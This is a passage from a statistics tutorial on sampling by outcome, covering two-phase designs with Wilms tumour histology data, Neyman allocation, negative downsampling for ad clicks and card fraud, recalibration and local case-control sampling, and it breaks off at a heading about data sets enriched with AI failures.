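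If the analyst still needs a penalty, she should apply it to the enriched sample first, then use FLIC to match the predictions to the sample's share of events, and only then subtract ln(f₁/f₀) from the intercept. Suppose the 50 people in Heinze's example were every case and one in 100 of the non-cases, so that the population had two events among 4,802 people:

| Steps after Firth's fit | Events predicted in the population |
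|---|---|
| FLIC, then subtract ln 100 | 2.0 |
| Subtract ln 100 only | 2.8 |
| Subtract ln 100, then FLIC on the sample | 179 |

In the last row, FLIC raises the predictions back to the sample's 4% and undoes the correction for sampling.

Weighting the records instead requires care with the scale of the weights. Multiplying every weight by 100 multiplies the log-likelihood by 100 but does not change the gradient of Firth's penalty. If the weights summed to the population size, the penalty would do little to reduce the bias from having few events.

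## Wilms tumour, and where to spend expert diagnoses

Investigators who sample by outcome often also have a rough measurement of the variable they want, and can use it to choose which people to measure accurately. Statisticians have tested ways of doing this using the records of children with Wilms tumour, a rare kidney cancer that intensive treatment usually cures.

A child's prospects depend partly on the tumour's *histology*, the appearance of its cells under a microscope, which pathologists class as favourable or unfavourable. In the National Wilms Tumor Study, a series of American trials, the child's own hospital read each tumour and a central laboratory read it again. Breslow, Lumley and Wellner (2012), in *Inference on Hazard Ratios and Survival Probabilities from Two-Phase Stratified Samples*, compare the two readings for 3,915 children:

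| | Hospital: favourable | Hospital: unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Central laboratory: favourable | 3,418 | 58 |
| Central laboratory: unfavourable | 115 | 324 |

The hospitals missed 26% of the unfavourable tumours and wrongly classed 2% of the favourable ones as unfavourable. *Two-phase analysis and study design for survival models with error-prone exposures* (2020) suggests that local pathologists see too few of these tumours to know them well. Overall agreement was still 96%, the same as in a British trial, *The treatment of Wilms' tumour* (2000). Because most tumours are favourable, high overall agreement is little evidence that hospitals can identify the rarer and more dangerous type.

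Of the 3,915 children, 669 relapsed, got worse or died from the treatment (all called "relapse" below). The odds ratio for relapse is 4.4 using the hospitals' readings. Lumley (2024), in *Two-phase designs in epidemiology*, writes that the hospital's reading can be treated as adding no information once the central one is known. On that assumption, the odds ratio for the central reading is about 6.0.

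Every tumour in the study had a central reading, so a statistician can test a method by hiding most of these readings and seeing how closely the rest reproduce the full result.

### A factory and its smokers

In *two-phase sampling*, investigators measure something cheap on everyone, then use it to choose who gets the expensive measurement. J. E. White proposed such a design in 1982 for studying a rare exposure and a rare disease. Cain and Breslow (1988), in *Logistic regression analysis and efficient design for two-stage studies*, extended the analysis to logistic regression with any number of predictors. One of their examples is a chemical company whose records show which workers handled a toxic substance and which fell ill, but not who smoked. Someone has to interview the workers to find that out. With invented numbers:

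| | Exposed, ill | Unexposed, ill | Exposed, well | Unexposed, well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 28 | 180 | 500 | 9,000 |
| Interviewed | 28 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Smokers among those interviewed | 24 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

The records alone give an odds ratio of 2.8 for exposure, with no adjustment for smoking. The design in the table includes 28 exposed workers who were ill and 50 who were well, whereas an ordinary case-control sample of the same size would include only about 13 and five.

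It also distorts the odds ratio. Among the interviewed smokers, the odds ratio for exposure is (24 × 20)/(40 × 30), or 0.4, and among the non-smokers it is 0.4 too. The selection-bias formula from the coffee study explains why. The four sampling fractions are 1, 1/3, 1/10 and 1/150, which multiply the true odds ratio by

$$\frac{1\times\frac{1}{150}}{\frac13\times\frac1{10}}=0.2$$

Dividing 0.4 by 0.2 gives the true value, 2.0, so smoking accounted for part of the original 2.8. The investigators set the fractions in this study, whereas nobody knew them in the coffee study. The odds ratio for smoking, 4, needs no correction because smoking did not affect who was interviewed.

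Cain and Breslow tried the method on 8,096 heart-surgery patients, of whom 202 died. They wanted the effect of sex on the risk of death, adjusted for measures of heart disease that they pretended to have for only 200 patients. The slopes for female sex, with standard errors in brackets, were:

| Patients with full measurements | Ordinary fit | Corrected using everyone's sex and outcome |
|---|---|---|
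| 100 deaths and 100 survivors | 0.65 (0.35) | 0.69 (0.19) |
| 50 from each combination of sex and outcome | −0.06 (0.30) | 0.72 (0.19) |
| All 8,096 | 0.63 (0.17) | |

In both samples the corrected standard error is only slightly larger than the one from measuring everybody. The ordinary formula treats the 200 patients as the whole study. For each of the four cells, the correction subtracts 1/n − 1/N from the variance, where n of the cell's N patients have full measurements. The correction doesn't reduce the variance of the slopes for the heart measurements, since only the 200 patients provide information about them.

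Cain and Breslow generally recommend the second, *balanced* design. For estimating an interaction between the exposure and another predictor, it was 1.4 to 2.9 times as efficient as the ordinary case-control sample when both included every case, and 3.3 to 6.5 times as efficient when both included only a small fraction of the cases. Breslow and Chatterjee (1999), in *Design and analysis of two‐phase studies with binary outcome*, likewise recommend roughly equal numbers per cell for the Wilms data. In theory, the design that estimates the exposure slope most precisely usually leaves at least one cell empty, but investigators who use it can't check for an interaction.

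### Weighting, raking and likelihood

The simplest analysis weights each child by the inverse of their selection probability, as in the travel surveys. These probabilities must be known, and none can be zero. A child without a central reading affects the result only by being counted in a cell.

*Calibration* of the weights makes more use of those children. Suppose that 3,000 children did not relapse and had favourable hospital readings, and that the central laboratory provides readings for 600 of them. Each of the 600 has a weight of 5. If 1,200 of the 3,000 had stage I disease, the least advanced, but only 220 of the 600 did, the weighted sample represents 1,100 stage I children instead of 1,200. Calibration raises the weights of the 220 to 5.45 and lowers those of the other 380 to 4.74, so the weighted totals match the actual counts of 1,200 and 1,800.

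With many variables, the analyst looks for weights wᵢ that stay as close as possible to the original weights dᵢ while reproducing the known totals of the variables Cᵢ. In the version called *raking*, the problem is

$$\text{minimize}\ \sum_{\text{sampled}}\left[w_i\ln\frac{w_i}{d_i}-w_i+d_i\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{\text{sampled}}w_iC_i=\sum_{\text{everyone}}C_i$$

The best variables to use are predictions of each child's *influence*, roughly how much the estimated slope would change if that child were left out. To get them, the analyst predicts the missing central readings from the hospital's reading and other data, fits the relapse model to all the children using predicted readings, and calculates each child's influence in that fit. If the prediction model is poor, raking gains little precision, but the estimates remain consistent.

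Lumley compared weighting with a calibration to disease stage in a version of the Wilms data with 4,088 children. The central readings he kept were those of every child who relapsed, every child with an unfavourable hospital reading, and 20% of the rest. His model lets the effect of stage depend on histology, so the stage slopes below apply to favourable tumours and the histology slope to stage I:

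| | All central readings | Weighted | Weighted and calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage II | 0.77 | 0.55 (0.20) | 0.78 (0.15) |
| Stage III | 0.77 | 0.48 (0.20) | 0.80 (0.15) |
| Stage IV | 1.05 | 1.00 (0.26) | 1.07 (0.18) |
| Unfavourable histology | 1.31 | 1.35 (0.31) | 1.46 (0.32) |

Calibration reduced the standard errors for stage by a quarter or more, because the hospitals had recorded every child's stage, but it did not reduce those for histology. Breslow and colleagues similarly found, from 10,000 simulated samples, that calibration often made the error from sampling negligible for predictors known for everyone. It helped moderately with other predictors if a good surrogate was available, and otherwise not at all.

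Maximum likelihood makes the strongest assumptions. Let y be relapse, x the central reading, a the hospital's reading and z the other predictors. A child without a central reading contributes the probability of the outcome averaged over the two readings the laboratory might have given:

$$P(y\mid z,a)=\sum_x P(y\mid x,z)\,P(x\mid z,a)$$

This requires a correct model for relapse. In this form it also requires that the hospital's reading add no information about relapse once the central reading is known. Breslow and Chatterjee found that maximum likelihood can be substantially more precise in two-phase studies. But *Optimal sampling for design-based estimators of regression models* (Chen and Lumley, 2021) cites work by Han and colleagues in which raking was more precise even when the model was only mildly wrong. The choice is much the same as in the oatmeal example, except that raking reduces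 the precision lost by taking the safer option.

### Neyman allocation

How many expert readings should each group get? In 1934 Jerzy Neyman answered this for surveys that estimate a total or an average. Let group h have N_h members, of whom n_h are measured, and let σ_h be the standard deviation of the measurement within it. The variance of the estimated total is

$$\sum_h\frac{N_h(N_h-n_h)\,\sigma_h^2}{n_h}=\sum_h\frac{N_h^2\sigma_h^2}{n_h}-\sum_hN_h\sigma_h^2$$

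Only the first sum on the right depends on the allocation. One more measurement in group h reduces it by about N_h²σ_h²/n_h². If this saving were larger in one group than in another, moving a measurement to the first group would lower the variance. At the best allocation the savings are therefore equal, which means that N_hσ_h/n_h is the same for every group and

$$n_h=n\,\frac{N_h\sigma_h}{\sum_kN_k\sigma_k}$$

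This is *Neyman allocation*. A group gets more measurements if it is large or if its members differ from one another.

Take a screening test that is positive for 1,000 people out of 100,000. Of the people who test positive, 30% have the condition, and of the 99,000 who test negative, 0.1% do, so 399 people have it in all. There is money for 1,000 expert diagnoses. For a yes-or-no label, σ is √(p(1 − p)):

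| | N | p | σ | Nσ | Expert diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 1,000 | 30% | 0.458 | 458 | 128 |
| Test negative | 99,000 | 0.1% | 0.0316 | 3,129 | 872 |

Most of the diagnoses go to people who almost certainly don't have the condition. There are so many of them that a small uncertainty about their rate becomes a large uncertainty about the total. Other allocations do worse:

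| Positives and negatives diagnosed | Standard error of the estimated 399 |
|---|---|
| 900 and 100 | 313 |
| Random sample, about 10 and 990 | 198 |
| 500 and 500 | 140 |
| 128 and 872 | 112 |

The formula requires the rates that the study is meant to estimate, but rough guesses are enough. If the investigators guessed that 0.01% or 1% of the negatives had the condition, instead of 0.1%, they would diagnose 316 or 44 of the positives, respectively. In either case, the standard error would rise only from 112 to 121.

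The best allocation can still give a poor estimate. On average, the experts would find 0.87 true cases among the 872 negatives, and there is a 42% chance that they would find none. The estimated total would then be about 300, and its standard error would include no uncertainty from the negatives. An exact upper limit is better because it shows that finding none in 872 is compatible with a rate of up to 0.34%, or about 340 missed cases.

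### When the target is a slope

For a regression slope, what matters is how much each record's influence varies within a group, so that spread replaces σ_h. In a logistic regression with one predictor and no true effect, the influence of record i is proportional to

$$(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-p)$$

where p is the overall risk. For a case, the second factor is 1 − p, which is nearly 1 when the outcome is rare. For a non-case it is −p, which is close to zero. Measuring x in a case therefore tells us far more about the slope than measuring it in a non-case. If s is the standard deviation of x, the products that determine Neyman allocation are

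$$\underbrace{Np}_{\text{cases}}\times(1-p)\,s\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{N(1-p)}_{\text{non-cases}}\times p\,s$$

Chen and Lumley prove that, for rare diseases and weak effects, the best split for a weighted analysis is one control per case, because the two products are equal. In the painkiller register, 1,000 × 0.999 and 999,000 × 0.001 are both 999.

The calculation is more complicated when histology has a strong effect and the hospital's reading is also available. Chen and Lumley worked out the best way to distribute about 1,338 central readings among the 3,915 children. For comparison, the right-hand column below gives the Neyman allocation for estimating the share of tumours that are unfavourable. This again relies on the assumption that the hospital's reading adds nothing about relapse once the central one is known.

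| Hospital reading and outcome | Children | Random sample | All relapses, equal controls | Best for the histology slope | Best for the share unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, no relapse | 3,026 | 1,034 | 507 | 736 | 800 |
| Unfavourable, no relapse | 220 | 75 | 162 | 144 | 175 |
| Favourable, relapse | 507 | 173 | 507 | 345 | 298 |
| Unfavourable, relapse | 162 | 55 | 162 | 113 | 65 |

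The best design for estimating the slope includes expert diagnoses for 458 of the children who relapsed, compared with 363 in the best design for estimating the share and 228 in a random sample. It leaves out some relapses because each of the 3,026 children in the largest group also has some influence on the estimate, and diagnosing only 507 of them would give each of those 507 a weight of six.

Across 2,000 simulated samples, the weighted histology slope had a standard error of 0.103 with random sampling, 0.089 with all relapses and an equal number of controls, and 0.083 with the best design. Raking lowered these to 0.098, 0.088 and 0.081. Using the hospital's reading to choose the sample helped more than using it to adjust the weights, and the simple design with equal numbers of relapses and controls gave most of the improvement over random sampling.

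In principle, raking calls for a different design, based on the spread of only the part of the influence that the cheap data cannot predict. For the Wilms data, this changed the best allocation only slightly and reduced the standard error from 0.081 to 0.079. If the cheap data predict the influence almost perfectly, the design hardly matters. In one of Chen and Lumley's simulations, the correlation was 0.99, and raking gave a standard error of 0.017 or 0.018 under all five designs they tried.

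When a study estimates several slopes, the best split is different for each. *Optimal Two‐Phase Sampling Designs for Generalized Raking Estimators With Multiple Parameters* is about finding compromises between these splits.

### Learning the spreads in waves

Chen and Lumley could calculate the best design because they had every central reading. Investigators who lack the full set can sample in *waves*. They label some records, estimate the spreads, and use the estimates to allocate the next batch.

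If the first wave in the screening example consists of 100 positives and 100 negatives, there is a 90% chance that the experts find no true case among the negatives. The estimated spread among the negatives is then zero, so Neyman's formula would assign the other 800 diagnoses to the positives, giving a final standard error of 313. Adding half a case and half a non-case to each group's counts, as Firth's penalty does, avoids the zero estimate. The formula then assigns all 800 to the negatives, and the standard error is 113, almost the best possible.

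*Optimal multi-wave sampling for regression modelling in two-phase designs* (2020) tested this kind of sampling on the Wilms data, with eight groups and 720 central readings. When the first wave took equal numbers from each group, two-wave sampling did not come close to the best design, whatever the size of that wave. The paper's method did better, partly because it used the data available for every child to plan the first wave. Before the central laboratory reads anything, the hospital's reading is accurate enough to give a fair idea of which children will be influential.

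Researchers now apply these designs to electronic health records, which cover many patients but contain errors that only a person reading the chart can correct. In *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification*, Lotspeich, Amorim and colleagues (2023) consider records in which both the outcome and the exposure may be wrong, and choose which charts to review so that the odds ratio estimate is as precise as possible. The investigators can't be sure who the cases are when they draw the sample, so they can't take every case.

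Investigators can also improve the measurement between waves. In *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling*, reviewers used a pilot wave to check that they agreed with one another and to revise their instructions. The next wave used the same sampling method with the revised instructions. If the instructions change a lot, investigators need to review the pilot charts again so that both waves measure the same thing.

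### When the expert is wrong

All these methods assume the expert's diagnosis is correct. For a rare condition, even a small error rate can badly distort an estimate. If the experts in the screening example wrongly diagnose 1% of healthy people, they add about 996 false cases to the 399 real ones, and the estimated rate rises from 0.40% to 1.40%.

If the expert's error rates are known, an analyst can correct the observed rate q:

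$$p=\frac{q-\text{false-positive rate}}{1-\text{false-negative rate}-\text{false-positive rate}}$$

With q at 1.40%, a false-positive rate of 1% and no false negatives, the correction gives 0.40%. If the analyst instead assumed a false-positive rate of 1.3%, it would give 0.10%. The correction is too sensitive to the assumed false-positive rate to rely on when false positives outnumber real cases.

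Spending part of the budget on second opinions is often better. Among the 872 negatives, the experts would diagnose about ten people, and another expert could re-examine all ten cheaply. This works if the two experts make different mistakes. Two pathologists with the same training may misread the same difficult slide, and their agreement would then be falsely reassuring.

In a regression, the effect of expert errors depends on whether they are related to the outcome. Suppose the central laboratory had wrongly called 5% of favourable tumours unfavourable. If it did so equally often for all children, the odds ratio of 6.0 would fall to 4.0. If it did so only for children who had relapsed, perhaps because the pathologist knew of the relapse and looked harder for abnormal cells, the odds ratio would rise to 7.0. Experts should therefore not know the outcome, and they should receive cases and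 controls in mixed order. They should also not see the cheap reading, so that they cannot copy it.

The Wilms data also make it possible to check the central laboratory's expert readings without a third reading. If the laboratory often made mistakes that the hospitals did not, the hospital's reading would still help to predict relapse among children with the same central reading. Lumley describes the hospital's reading as a pure surrogate, which implies that it does not help, and this is good evidence that the central laboratory is accurate. The check cannot detect mistakes that both the laboratory and the hospital make.

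## Ad clicks, card fraud and web spam

Expert diagnoses are scarce in the Wilms tumour data. A company that predicts ad clicks already has the outcome and predictors for every record, but it needs computing time to fit a model to them. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes Google's search advertising system, which used logistic regression with billions of coefficients. Such a system may make billions of predictions a day.

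Few ads get a click, so engineers keep the clicks and discard most of the other records, which they call *negative downsampling*. Fithian and Hastie list some uses for the time saved, such as comparing more models or refitting a model more often as conditions change. If 0.1% of ads are clicked, the rule for controls per case shows how little information most non-clicks add:

| Share of non-clicks kept | Share of all records kept | Non-clicks per click | Efficiency |
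|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.1% | 100 | 99% |
| 2.5% | 2.6% | 25 | 96% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 10 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.1 | 9% |

### Facebook's correction and Google's weights

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes a model that combines decision trees with logistic regression and outperformed either method alone by over 3%. Facebook's engineers tried keeping between 10% and 0.01% of the non-clicks. The rate had a large effect on accuracy, and keeping about 2.5% worked best. The efficiency rule explains why very low rates did badly. But under that rule 10% should do slightly better than 2.5%, so the exact optimum probably depends on how Facebook trained the model.

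A model trained on such data predicts far too many clicks. If p is its prediction and w is the share of non-clicks kept, Facebook's corrected probability is

$$q=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/w}$$

With w = 0.01, a prediction of 0.5 becomes 0.5/50.5, or 0.0099. To see where the formula comes from, divide q by 1 − q and take logarithms:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\ln w$$

The sample includes every click and a fraction w of the non-clicks, so f₁ = 1 and f₀ = w. Adding ln w is therefore the same as subtracting ln(f₁/f₀), so Facebook's formula is equivalent to the intercept correction.

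The correction never changes which of two ads has the higher predicted probability, but it can change which one wins an auction. Suppose an auction ranks ads by the bid per click multiplied by the probability of a click. One advertiser bids $1 for an ad with a 2% chance of a click, worth 2 cents each time the ad appears. Another bids $3 for an ad with a 0.5% chance, worth 1.5 cents. Without the correction, and with w = 0.01, the model would predict probabilities of 67% and 33%. The ads would seem to be worth 67 cents and $1.00, so the second ad would win even though it is worth less.

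McMahan and colleagues at Google instead weighted the records. They kept every search with at least one ad click and a fraction r of the other searches, and gave each ad from those other searches a weight of 1/r. Sampling whole searches saves work because many predictors depend on the words of the search, which the system then processes only once.

A single intercept correction would be wrong under this plan. An unclicked ad always enters the sample if it appeared beside a clicked one, and otherwise enters with probability r. Suppose r is 0.01, and that 20% of unclicked ads in shopping searches appear beside a clicked one, compared with 2% in other searches. The sample then includes 20.8% of the unclicked shopping ads but only 3.0% of the rest. An unweighted fit would underestimate the odds of a click in shopping searches, relative to other searches, by a factor of seven. The weights remove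 this error because they are based on each record's actual chance of selection.

McMahan and colleagues report that even fairly aggressive sampling had a very mild effect on accuracy and that the exact value of r mattered little, but they give no figures for either result. Weighting can reduce precision, but this matters much less to a company with a huge number of clicks than it did in Imbens's small samples.

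### Card fraud

A guide to fraud detection by the software company KNIME uses a public data set of 284,807 payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013. Of these, 492 (0.172%) were fraudulent, so a program that called every payment genuine would be right 99.8% of the time and catch no fraud. *When Is Undersampling Effective in Unbalanced Classification Tasks?* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015) examines the common remedy of discarding genuine payments until the two groups are closer in size.

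In the card data, keeping all the frauds and an equal number of genuine payments means that w is 492/284,315, or 0.00173. The corrected probabilities are then:

| Prediction from the balanced sample | Corrected probability of fraud |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.009% |
| 50% | 0.17% |
| 96.8% | 5% |
| 99.83% | 50% |

The correction affects which payments a bank should check. In KNIME's example, missing a fraud costs the amount of the payment, while flagging a payment has an administrative cost. If a check costs €5 and the payment is €100, the bank should check when the chance of fraud is above 5%. If the bank applied that threshold to uncorrected predictions from the balanced sample, it would flag payments with a chance of fraud as low as about 1 in 11,000.

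Dal Pozzolo and colleagues use Bayes' rule to derive the relationship between the two sets of probabilities. They conclude that undersampling has two main effects on a classifier. It increases the variance, because there are fewer records, and it warps the probabilities. If p is the true probability of fraud and p_s the probability in the sample, then

$$p_s=\frac{p}{p+w(1-p)},\qquad \frac{dp_s}{dp}=\frac{w}{\left[p+w(1-p)\right]^2}$$

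In the card data, this slope is above 1 when p is below about 4% and below 1 when p is higher. Payments with a 0.1% and a 0.2% chance of fraud are 17 percentage points apart in the balanced sample, while those with a 50% and a 60% chance are less than 0.1 points apart. If a classifier's errors are about the same size at every probability, undersampling can therefore improve its ranking of low-risk payments and worsen its ranking of high-risk ones. The average benefit is hard to predict because it depends on which payments the classifier will score.

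### Trees, neural networks and recalibration

Sampling shifts the true log-odds by the same constant whatever model the analyst uses, so a neural network that learned the sample's true probabilities would need only the intercept correction. In practice, models learn these probabilities imperfectly, and the correction can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose that 95% of a group of sampled records are clicks, but an overconfident network predicts 99.9%. With w = 0.01, the true probability in the population is 16%, but the corrected prediction is 91%.

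A decision tree can produce an even worse error. Suppose one of its groups contains five frauds and 1,000 genuine payments in the full card data, so the risk is 0.5%. There is an 18% chance that none of those genuine payments remain in the balanced sample. If so, the tree predicts a 100% chance of fraud, which no finite correction can lower. Adding half a payment of each kind, as Firth's penalty does in a simple table, would give a corrected probability of 1.9%, which is still almost four times too high.

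Sampling the non-events also changes how strongly a penalty shrinks the slopes, and correcting the intercept does not undo this. With 1,000 rare events and all the non-events, the data contain about 1,000 units of information about the intercept. With 1,000 of each, they contain only 2,000 × ¼, or 500. When effects are weak, the information about the slopes also falls by half, so a ridge penalty of the same size shrinks them about twice as strongly.

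Engineers can instead recalibrate a model by comparing its predictions with outcomes in data that have the population's share of events. In *Platt's scaling*, they fit a logistic regression with the model's prediction as the only predictor. *Using Platt’s Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* points out that this popular method was not designed to correct for undersampling. One difficulty is that the required correction is linear in the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], not in p. If the engineer uses the log-odds as the predictor, a slope of 1 and an intercept of ln w reproduce the exact correction, and a slope below 1 also reduces overconfidence. This version still can't correct errors that aren't linear in the log-odds.

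Google added a calibration layer to correct errors that remained after weighting. McMahan and colleagues first fitted q = γp^κ, where p is the original prediction, q is the corrected one, γ scales all the predictions up or down and κ changes how fast q rises with p. A more flexible curve, made of straight segments that never slope downwards, reduced the errors much more at both ends of the range. The researchers could not give a theoretical guarantee for the calibration, because the system's predictions affect which ads people see and therefore which clicks it can learn from.

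### Balancing without a computing problem

Many analysts balance their data even when they could easily fit a model to all of it, because they believe a model can't learn from groups of unequal size. Medical statisticians tested this belief with simulations and with data on diagnosing ovarian cancer. They tried discarding non-events, duplicating events, and SMOTE, which creates artificial events between real ones with similar predictors. They used ordinary logistic regression and ridge regression.

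All three methods produced models that greatly overestimated the risk, and none improved the AUC. The balanced models detected more of the events at a threshold of 50%, but lowering the threshold of a model fitted to the original data had a similar effect. If 20% of patients have cancer, balancing changes a patient's predicted risk from 10% to 31%, so a doctor who needs the actual risk must undo the balancing. In later simulations, other kinds of machine-learning model overestimated the risk in the same way, and recalibration did not always correct it.

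This evidence is about prediction when all the data are available. It doesn't count against sampling to save money or computing time, if the analyst corrects for the sampling.

Analysts who want to favour a rare category can do so without discarding anything. *Logit adjustment* subtracts the logarithm of each category's share of the data from the model's score for that category before choosing the highest. With two categories and an event share of τ, it predicts an event when

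$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}>0$$

which means whenever p is greater than τ. For the card data, the threshold is 0.17%, the same as a threshold of 50% in the balanced sample. This rule minimizes the average of the error rates in the two categories, so a mistake about a fraud counts as much as mistakes about 578 genuine payments. Engineers can also build the adjustment into the training, so that the model learns the adjusted scores directly. It suits a program that should recognize rare and common animals equally well. A bank that knows what each mistake costs should set its threshold from those costs.

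### Local case-control sampling

Negative downsampling treats all non-events alike, but some are much more informative than others. Fithian and Hastie distinguish *marginal imbalance*, where one outcome is rare overall, from *conditional imbalance*, where the predictors make the outcome easy to guess for most records. Spam filtering has conditional imbalance even when half the messages are spam. Sampling by outcome can't exploit that conditional imbalance, because neither outcome is rare.

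Their method, *local case-control sampling*, starts with a rough *pilot* model that gives each record a predicted probability p̃(x). It keeps a record with probability

$$a(x,y)=|y-\tilde p(x)|$$

If the pilot model gives a web page a 2% chance of being spam, the method keeps the page with probability 98% if it is spam and 2% if it is not. The method therefore tends to keep records whose actual outcomes had a low probability under the pilot model.

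The sampling fractions now depend on x, so the term they add to the log-odds does too. If the true log-odds are f(x) and the pilot's are α̃ + β̃ᵀx, then

$$\text{log-odds in the sample}=f(x)+\ln\frac{1-\tilde p(x)}{\tilde p(x)}=f(x)-\tilde\alpha-\tilde\beta^\top x$$

The analyst fits an ordinary logistic regression to the sample, then adds α̃ to the fitted intercept and β̃ to the fitted slopes. If the pilot is exactly right, the fitted coefficients are close to zero before this addition, because events and non-events are equally likely in the sample at every x. Among 10,000 pages that each have a 2% chance of being spam, the method would keep 196 of the 200 spam pages and 196 of the 9,800 others.

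When the model is correct, the variance of the result is exactly twice that of a fit to the full data. In the full data, a record with event probability p contributes information in proportion to p(1 − p). With a perfect pilot, the sample includes it with probability p(1 − p) if it is an event and (1 − p)p if it is not, or 2p(1 − p) in total. A record in the sample has an even chance of being an event, so it contributes ½ × ½. Its expected contribution is therefore

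$$2p(1-p)\times\tfrac14=\tfrac12\,p(1-p)$$

On average, each record contributes half as much information to the local case-control sample as to the full data, whatever its predictors, so the variance of every coefficient estimate doubles. Fithian and Hastie prove this for large samples, assuming that the logistic model is correct and that the pilot estimate is consistent and independent of the data. A random half of the records would give the same variance, but the local sample can be far smaller.

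To lower the variance further, the analyst can multiply every selection probability by a constant c. If the result is greater than 1, she keeps the record and gives it that weight. The variance is then at most 1 + 1/c times that of the full data. With c = 5, it is at most 20% higher. When outcomes are easy to predict, the sample becomes about three times as large, rather than five times, because it already contained nearly all the surprising records.

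### When the logistic form is wrong

The oatmeal example showed that an ordinary case-control fit can miss the population's best-fitting model. Local case-control sampling converges to that model if the pilot does. In a fit to the full data, a non-event with predicted probability p̃ pulls on the coefficients in proportion to p̃. In the local sample, that factor is ½, but the record is included only with probability p̃, so its average pull is half as strong. The same holds for events, with 1 − p̃ in place of p̃. Because every average pull is halved, the pulls balance at the same coefficients as in the full data.

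Fithian and Hastie tested the method on simulated data, running each simulation 1,000 times. When the logistic form was wrong, there were five predictors and 1% of the records were events. The local method used 1,000 records for the pilot and 1,000 for the final fit, so the other methods got about 2,000. When the form was right, there were 50 predictors, 10% of records were events, and the samples were ten times as large. The errors below add up over the slopes:

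| | Squared bias, wrong form | Variance, wrong form | Squared bias, right form | Variance, right form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local case-control | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.039 |
| Weighted case-control | 0.023 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Ordinary case-control | 0.15 | 0.043 | 0.06 | 0.87 |

When the model's form was wrong, the ordinary method had a large bias and the weighted method a large variance, while the local method had less of both. When the form was right, the local method's variance was 22 times smaller than the ordinary method's. Outcomes in that simulation were so easy to predict that a local sample would contain about 1 in 200 of the population's records. Because a local sample has half the information in the full data, each sampled record carried about as much information as 100 records drawn at random.

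### The web-spam experiment

Fithian and Hastie also used 350,000 real web pages, about 60% of which were spam designed to manipulate search engines. The predictors were the frequencies of 99 units of text. Spam was common, but a good pilot model could predict whether most pages were spam so well that local sampling would keep only about 10% of the pages.

They drew 100,000 pages at random, treated these as the full data set, and repeated the experiment 100 times. The pilot again counted toward the local method's sample size, so that method used about 10,000 pages for the pilot and 10,000 for the final sample, while the case-control methods had 20,000.

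In theory, the local method's variance should be twice that of a fit to all 100,000 pages, plus a little more because the logistic form is not exact and the pilot has its own errors. Ordinary case-control sampling should have about five times the variance of the full fit, the same as a random fifth of the data. The results for the 100 coefficients were reasonably close to these predictions, though the predictions were a bit optimistic. If the company already had a pilot, such as yesterday's spam filter, a fair comparison would give the case-control methods only 10,000 pages, which would double their variance.

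### Choosing what to minimize

In *Surprise sampling*, Shen, Chen and Yu (2020) derive the selection probabilities that best serve a chosen purpose, which Fithian and Hastie had not done. All their designs for logistic regression keep Fithian and Hastie's |y − p̃(x)| but multiply it by a measure of how much the record's predictors matter for that purpose. *Optimal Subsampling for Large Sample Logistic Regression* (2017) had used the same approach to minimize the total squared error of the coefficients around the full-data fit.

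An invented example with one yes-or-no predictor shows how much the purpose matters. A bank has 900 frauds among payments at home and 100 among payments abroad, and fraud is rare in both groups. It can afford to use 400 records. If the pilot is accurate, every design keeps equal numbers of frauds and genuine payments within each group, but the designs divide the records differently between groups:

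| What the design minimizes | Frauds kept, home and abroad | Standard error, log-odds at home | Standard error, slope for payments abroad | Prediction error above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated target (local case-control) | 180 and 20 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Total squared error of the coefficients | 117 and 83 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 11% |
| Prediction error | 150 and 50 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0% |
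| Error in the slope | 100 and 100 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 25% |

Prediction error here means the extra error from fitting the model to a sample instead of knowing its true coefficients. Local case-control sampling gives the most precise risk estimate for payments at home but a poor estimate of the slope. The design that minimizes total squared error gives almost the best slope estimate in this example, but it depends on the units of the predictors. Measuring a distance in metres instead of kilometres makes its slope smaller, along with the squared error of the slope estimate, so the design gives that slope less importance.

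Later work builds on the theory in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* by keeping every event and sampling the non-events, with sampling probabilities based on a pilot estimate and chosen to minimize the variance. If f(x) is the log-odds in the full data and π(x) is the chance of keeping a non-event, the log-odds in the sample are f(x) − ln π(x). The analyst includes the known term − ln π(x) in the fit instead of weighting the records. Researchers have tried this on click data with more than 300 billion records.

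### A poor pilot

If the logistic form is right, a poor pilot does not bias the local case-control estimate in large samples, but it can make the estimate very imprecise. For example, if each record in a group of 10,000 has a 1% chance of an event but the pilot estimates 0.01%, the sample would include nearly all of the 100 events but, on average, only one of the 9,900 non-events. There is a 37% chance that it would include no non-events, in which case the outcomes in that group would be separated.

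A poor pilot also causes bias if the model's form is wrong. Ordinary case-control sampling is the extreme case, because it amounts to using a pilot with an intercept and no slopes. Shen and colleagues avoid this bias by weighting each sampled record by the inverse of its selection probability, so their estimate is consistent even if the pilot is not. If the pilot is accurate and the model is correct, weighting a local case-control sample this way does not reduce precision in large samples. With the pilot in the example above, however, the one remaining non-event would have a weight of 10,000, and the estimate would depend heavily on which record it was.

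Fithian and Hastie suggest using an earlier model as the pilot or, if there is none, fitting one to a weighted case-control sample about as large as the final sample. They found that moderate errors in the pilot did little harm. In the simulation with 50 predictors, the pilot was fifty times less efficient than the final estimate. But they do not guarantee that any given pilot sample size is large enough.

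An analyst can limit the damage by setting a minimum selection probability, such as 1 in 1,000, and using the actual probabilities in the correction. In the example, about ten non-events would then remain instead of one. A minimum is especially useful if the pilot's data were separated, because its slopes may then be so large that some kinds of record would almost never enter the sample.

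## Data sets enriched with AI failures

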